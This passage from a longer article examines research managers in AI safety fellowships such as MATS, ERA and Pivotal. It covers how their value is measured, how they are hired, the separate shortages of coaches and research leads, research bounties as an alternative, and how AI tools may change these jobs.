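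Ratings from later cohorts are not much help in measuring the effect of research managers. *MATS fellow selection* (MATS, 2026) reports that mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 from cohort 6 to cohort 9. All four cohorts came after MATS introduced research managers, so there is no earlier group to compare them with. Mentors also tended to give a scholar similar marks for everything, so the ratings are poor at detecting a gain in one area, such as planning. MATS's 2024 alumni survey has the opposite problem, since it covered only earlier cohorts, up to summer 2023.

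Another encouraging change is that the number of scholars who saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety fell during the winter programme, after rising during the summer 2023 one. Rocket and colleagues thought the winter scholars had focused more on publishable projects and changed direction less often. Research managers are supposed to help with that, but so are mentors, and the winter scholars also had two more weeks to finish.

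A fairer test would need a comparison group. When a reader suggested a randomised trial, Bye replied that there were no suitable clients to leave uncoached, because Bye tried to take on everyone who was a good fit. MATS could avoid turning anyone away by randomly giving half its streams a research manager in the first week and the rest one after the mid-programme research plan. Graders who didn't know which streams had managers could then compare the plans. MATS has found that plan grades only weakly match mentors' opinions of scholars, so it would be worth comparing finished papers too, although by then both groups would have had a manager. Scholars in the same stream share a mentor and often a project, so even a cohort of 120 would give far fewer than 120 independent results. MATS would probably need several cohorts to detect a gain of 10%.

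## Hiring research managers and the shortage across AI safety

In the winter 2023-24 survey, 40% of the mentors who had a research manager wanted theirs to have more research experience. That is only about six people. MATS still made research experience a key factor when hiring managers for summer 2024.

One research manager who had worked at MATS for six months thought the most important quality in a new manager was wanting to help people, which seemed innate. New managers could learn project management and AI safety later. This manager didn't enjoy doing research and thought new managers didn't need to want to do it.

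Kidd, who has helped lead MATS since 2022 and is now its chief executive, has a different view. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Kidd said that people can pick up operations skills by joining a well-run organisation, but that technical skills are harder to learn on the job. Kidd compared the role to that of a technical program manager at a software company, who may rarely write code but will struggle without knowing how.

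The two views are easier to reconcile if research experience means having done some kind of research, not being an expert in the scholar's topic. In the invented example, Dana's manager knew little about training language models but knew to ask what each result would mean. Someone who has never run an experiment might not think to ask that.

ERA, a Cambridge fellowship for research on existential risks, surveyed its fellows after its 2023 programme. Some said their manager's knowledge of the subject had profoundly shaped their project, while others had less need of it. Most got considerably more from discussing the research with their mentor, so a manager's expertise probably matters most when the mentor is hard to reach.

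MATS now accepts a wide range of backgrounds for research managers. In its October advertisement, it asks for two to five years' experience in some combination of project management, research management, people management, technical research, governance and mentoring. It requires listening skills and empathy, and lists a PhD or a coaching background as desirable. Applicants can also offer a speciality in theory, engineering, management or communication. According to Kidd, most of MATS's research managers have some academic experience, and others have come from data science, product management, start-ups or consulting.

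This range makes sense for a team, since MATS can match a scholar who has a remote mentor with a manager who knows the field, and a scholar who keeps missing deadlines with an experienced project manager. A small programme with one manager can't match people this way. When hiring, it could give candidates a muddled project summary to see whether they ask good questions, then have them talk to someone playing a scholar who insists that everything is fine.

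### Senior managers and small teams

As MATS grows, it needs senior managers to supervise its research managers. According to MATS's *Senior Research Manager* (2026), an advertisement from March, a senior manager starts with a team of three or four research managers, who together support 20 to 64 scholars. The summer 2026 cohort of 120 would therefore need two to six such teams.

Three managers sharing 20 scholars would have about seven each, or roughly ten hours of work a week at Holmes's estimate of 90 minutes per scholar. Four managers sharing 64 would have 16 each, or 24 hours a week. A load of 16 is possible if most scholars need little help, but it leaves managers much less spare time in weeks when several scholars have papers due.

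Senior managers meet each of their research managers every week, give them feedback and track how scholars and mentors rate the team. They also tell MATS's research director or London director which scholars and projects are at risk. A new manager who is too gentle with scholars may not realize it, but a senior manager who hears about all of that manager's projects can point it out before the cohort ends.

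MATS asks senior managers for at least three years of management experience and two years in a technical industry, but not for a research background. It has also promoted research managers to lead teams. An experienced coach who takes over a team, as Holmes did, has less time for scholars, so MATS has to hire someone else to support them.

### Two different shortages

People who say that AI safety is short of research managers can mean different jobs. Some mean people who coach researchers and organise their work, as MATS's managers do. Others mean research leads, who can set a research direction and supervise other researchers in it. Hiring more coaches won't help an organisation much if it has nobody who can judge the quality of its research.

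In 2024, MATS asked 31 leaders and hiring managers at AI safety organisations what staff they wanted. Kidd described the results in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview recorded around the start of 2026. MATS divided people into "connectors", who start new lines of research, "iterators", who carry out research within existing ones, and "amplifiers", who help others do more. Kidd counts many MATS research managers as amplifiers.

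Iterators were most in demand overall, but organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted amplifiers. These organisations had trouble finding good people managers who also had enough research experience, which Kidd likened to hitting "two bullseyes". This is fairly direct evidence of a shortage of people like MATS's managers, although the interviews are now more than two years old. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, MATS replied that it had not formally checked.

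The evidence for a shortage of research leads is more recent. In MATS's 23 interviews in late 2025, employers said that a senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before quality suffers. Organisations therefore hired people who needed little supervision, even when they had money to train others. Some larger organisations could have supervised more staff but lacked permission to hire them. MATS describes the study as a collection of impressions, not a count, and it spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical research.

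The same interviews showed growing demand for amplifiers, especially in governance, but this included people who manage projects across several organisations or turn technical work into policy, as well as people who support researchers. *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes an even broader shortage, which includes chief operating officers, chiefs of staff, recruiting leads and programme managers. A fellowship can infer little about how easily it could hire a coach from a shortage of chief operating officers.

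Kidd also told Into AI Safety that mentorship was still the main bottleneck in AI safety. Yet 275 people had applied to be mentors for one summer cohort, and MATS turned down about 80% of them. Kidd said 100 to 150 of the rejected applicants were good enough for MATS, and has been passing their names to other programmes.

More people are willing to mentor part-time than MATS can use. Those it didn't choose may be weaker mentors, and an employer needs someone who can supervise staff all year, not for an hour a week. But a fellowship that wanted to grow could probably find more mentors who are good enough, and would need managers, money and offices to use them. The shortage of coaches may be more pressing for fellowships, while the shortage of research leads is probably more pressing for employers.

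A MATS research manager eases the shortage of research leads by saving existing mentors time, although the median saving is only four hours per cohort. Managers can't replace mentors, and they may make it harder to spot future research leads. Employers told MATS that three months was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who work well only under close supervision. A manager who helps set every weekly goal could make a scholar look more independent than they are. Mentors writing references should therefore ask the manager how much help the scholar needed.

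### Research managers at other programmes

ERA gave its managers a bigger role in setting up projects. Before the 2023 fellowship began, they selected fellows, worked on their research proposals and helped find them mentors. During the programme, they spent an hour a week meeting each fellow and half an hour preparing, the same total as Holmes's estimate. Comments on drafts, discussions of ideas and careers, and casual conversations could take up to three more hours.

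Fellows generally rated this support highly, but its value depended on how involved their mentor was, how well the manager knew the field and how much help the fellow felt they needed. Some fellows complained that the managers were too junior. ERA doubted that more senior people would have wanted the job, and noted that it had first advertised the post as "Cause Area Lead", which may have attracted different applicants.

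Pivotal Research, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London for about 25 people, has a system much closer to MATS's. Fellows meet their mentor every week, and a research manager also helps them each week to define their project, overcome obstacles and plan their career. Pivotal's detailed guide to the role would be useful to anyone setting up a similar scheme. Pivotal's choice of a similar system is only weak evidence that the system works, because Kidd has advised Pivotal since 2024.

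Smaller programmes often can't justify a full-time manager all year. For its winter 2025 fellowship, Pivotal Research advertised fixed-term posts at 70% to 100% of full-time hours. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which runs fellowships in Massachusetts, instead has a *Research Manager, AI Safety* post that is 70% research management and the rest programme management. This gives the manager steady work between cohorts, but the busiest weeks for organising the programme may also be when fellows most need help.

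Another advertisement, *Research Manager, AI Governance*, offers part-time, fixed-term work in London supporting 8 to 14 fellows, and is open to people early in their careers. At 90 minutes per fellow each week, 14 fellows would take 21 hours. Holmes has since become a research manager at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, where the role differs significantly from the one at MATS. Because the title can cover different jobs, applicants should ask who sets the research direction and how many people they would support.

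### Why few people apply

Most routes into AI safety lead towards research. In 80,000 Hours' *Building the field of AI safety*, Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support people entering the field, estimate that fellowships will train around 2,000 researchers in 2026 and only about 300 people for other work. Most participants in Kairos's fellowship for organisers of university AI safety groups have gone on to pursue research, although their experience would suit them to building programmes.

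Kairos and Constellation argue that people who can run programmes and organisations are now harder to find than researchers. One fellowship at IAPS, a policy research institute, drew thousands of applications, but IAPS's advertisement for someone to help run it attracted only a few qualified people. Other organisations report dozens of qualified applicants for a research post but only zero to five for other posts, even when hundreds of people apply. Much of Kairos and Constellation's evidence is anecdotal, and they were recruiting for a new programme to train people for such roles when they made the argument.

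Research managers have no equivalent of a research fellowship to prepare them. Kidd told Into AI Safety that the field has no good way to train amplifiers and that relatively few MATS alumni have taken such jobs. This is partly because MATS looks for people who can become research leads or start new programmes quickly. Claire Short is one of the alumni who did take such a job, as a research manager at MATS.

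Other people's opinions of the job may also put candidates off. Some of MATS's operations staff told Kidd that when they said what they did at AI safety offices, people's faces fell. Research managers are closer to the research and may get a better reception, but they still produce less work than researchers that they can show a future employer. 80,000 Hours says it is easier to move from research into jobs that support the field than to move back. Researchers who might later want to return therefore have a good reason not to leave.

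The case for moving from research to research management depends on how good a researcher someone is. According to 80,000 Hours, a skilled researcher who becomes a research manager can shape dozens of projects instead of one. But the manager may add only a little to each. Filan estimates that a manager with six scholars adds about as much output as one average scholar. A researcher who is much more productive than an average scholar, or who could soon supervise others, might contribute more by staying in research.

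The best candidates are probably people who understand research but would rather support researchers than do research themselves. Kidd says that many amplifiers are researchers who burned out, and gives their own career as an example. The field loses little research by hiring these people, whereas recruiting a promising future research lead would ease the shortage of research managers but worsen the shortage of research leads.

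### Short contracts as a way in

A contract of about three months lets a researcher try research management without giving up research for good. One researcher, who managed six groups on a programme called MARS in winter 2025-26, recommends this to people who have done some AI safety research but don't yet have a full-time job. In the researcher's example, a manager looks after five groups, each with one mentor and three or four junior researchers. In three months, the manager sees five ways of running a project, which would take more than a year for someone working on one project at a time. The manager also meets five mentors who might recommend them for a job.

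Working as a research manager could help someone become a research lead, since the job includes setting priorities, dividing up work and keeping a group going when results are bad. It doesn't replace supervised practice in choosing research questions, which managers mostly leave to mentors.

The researcher also notes that managers make no progress on their own research, may lose momentum on existing projects, and can find looking after other people emotionally tiring. Someone without a first-author paper should probably write one first, because it is likely to help them more. The argument is deliberately one-sided because it is meant to point out benefits that people overlook.

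Short contracts are less attractive for the programme, which has to train new managers for each cohort and may lose them just as they become good at the job. Such contracts may also bring back the problem of junior managers that ERA's fellows complained about. A short contract makes most sense when an experienced manager can supervise the newcomer and the programme wants to keep those who do well.

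People with other jobs can try similar work part-time. The MATS manager who put helping people first recommends mentoring for Algoverse, a research programme that has separate technical experts and gives its mentors training, a guide and weekly check-ins. The manager also suggests applying to MATS, because the application process gives a good idea of the work. MATS did not hire this manager at first, but offered them a job three months later.

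### Growing without more mentors

A mentoring programme has to find more people each time it grows, even if it has plenty of research managers. Before joining MATS, Boyd Kane was not fully convinced that adding more fellowships could meet the demand for places. *Industrializing a small field* summarises the argument that fellowships turn away qualified applicants because mentors' capacity doesn't grow with the number of applicants. Kane did not want programmes to lower their standards, but thought the field was wasting people who already met them.

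Kane proposed offering bounties for research. A researcher would publish a question, an organisation would put up money for an answer, and anyone could try to win it without needing a place on a programme. Even a small bounty would show newcomers that an experienced researcher thought the question worth months of work. A successful answer could also help them get a job with the person who asked it.

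Someone still has to decide whether an answer is good enough, which Kane recognised would be difficult. One suggestion was a prediction market, where people bet on whether a paper will reach a certain number of citations. The organisation offering the bounty would bet that it won't, and the paper's authors would bet that it will, just before publication. If the paper reached that number, the authors would win the organisation's money.

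A MATS mentor replied that checking answers takes a lot of time and that few important questions are precise enough for a bounty. The mentor expected an hour of mentoring at MATS to produce more research than an hour of setting and judging bounties. Kane then doubted whether the scheme could work without significantly burdening researchers.

Other readers pointed out that bounties pay only after the work is done. One would have accepted a £40,000-a-year grant with a good chance of winning another £20,000, but could not afford to work unpaid for nine months in the hope of £60,000. Another objected that citations favour people who already have academic connections, and that a year is a long time to wait for feedback.

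Bounties could work for well-defined questions whose answers are easy to check, if the people attempting them have another income. They seem a poor substitute for most of what MATS does. Research leads would spend more time reading submissions from strangers and less time advising a few people, and newcomers who got stuck would have no mentor or research manager to ask.

### How AI tools may change the jobs

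The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 said senior engineers got much more out of AI coding tools than juniors. Juniors often accepted badly designed code that somebody later had to rewrite. Within two to five years, the employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work and more people with good research judgement who could direct AI systems.

Kidd predicted on The Cognitive Revolution that amplifiers would probably become the people most in demand within a year or two. He reasoned that as AI tools reduced the technical skill needed to contribute, research would be limited more by a shortage of people who can manage others. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) similarly expects the field to rely more on experienced managers who can oversee work produced by AI.

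These predictions support hiring research leads more clearly than they support hiring coaches. Someone has to judge whether an AI system's experiment is sound, and a MATS research manager leaves that judgment to the mentor. But AI tools may let a scholar run ten experiments in the time one used to take, which makes it easier to stay busy without learning anything. That could make a manager who asks what each result would change more useful.

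AI tools can also do some of the coaching. One student researching AI alignment without a prestigious affiliation said these tools already helped with quick feedback, literature summaries and experiment ideas, but did not replace a mentor. A scholar could use one to turn a research plan into weekly goals. An AI tool would be less able to notice that two people in a stream had stopped speaking to each other, or to persuade a busy mentor to give one of them more time.
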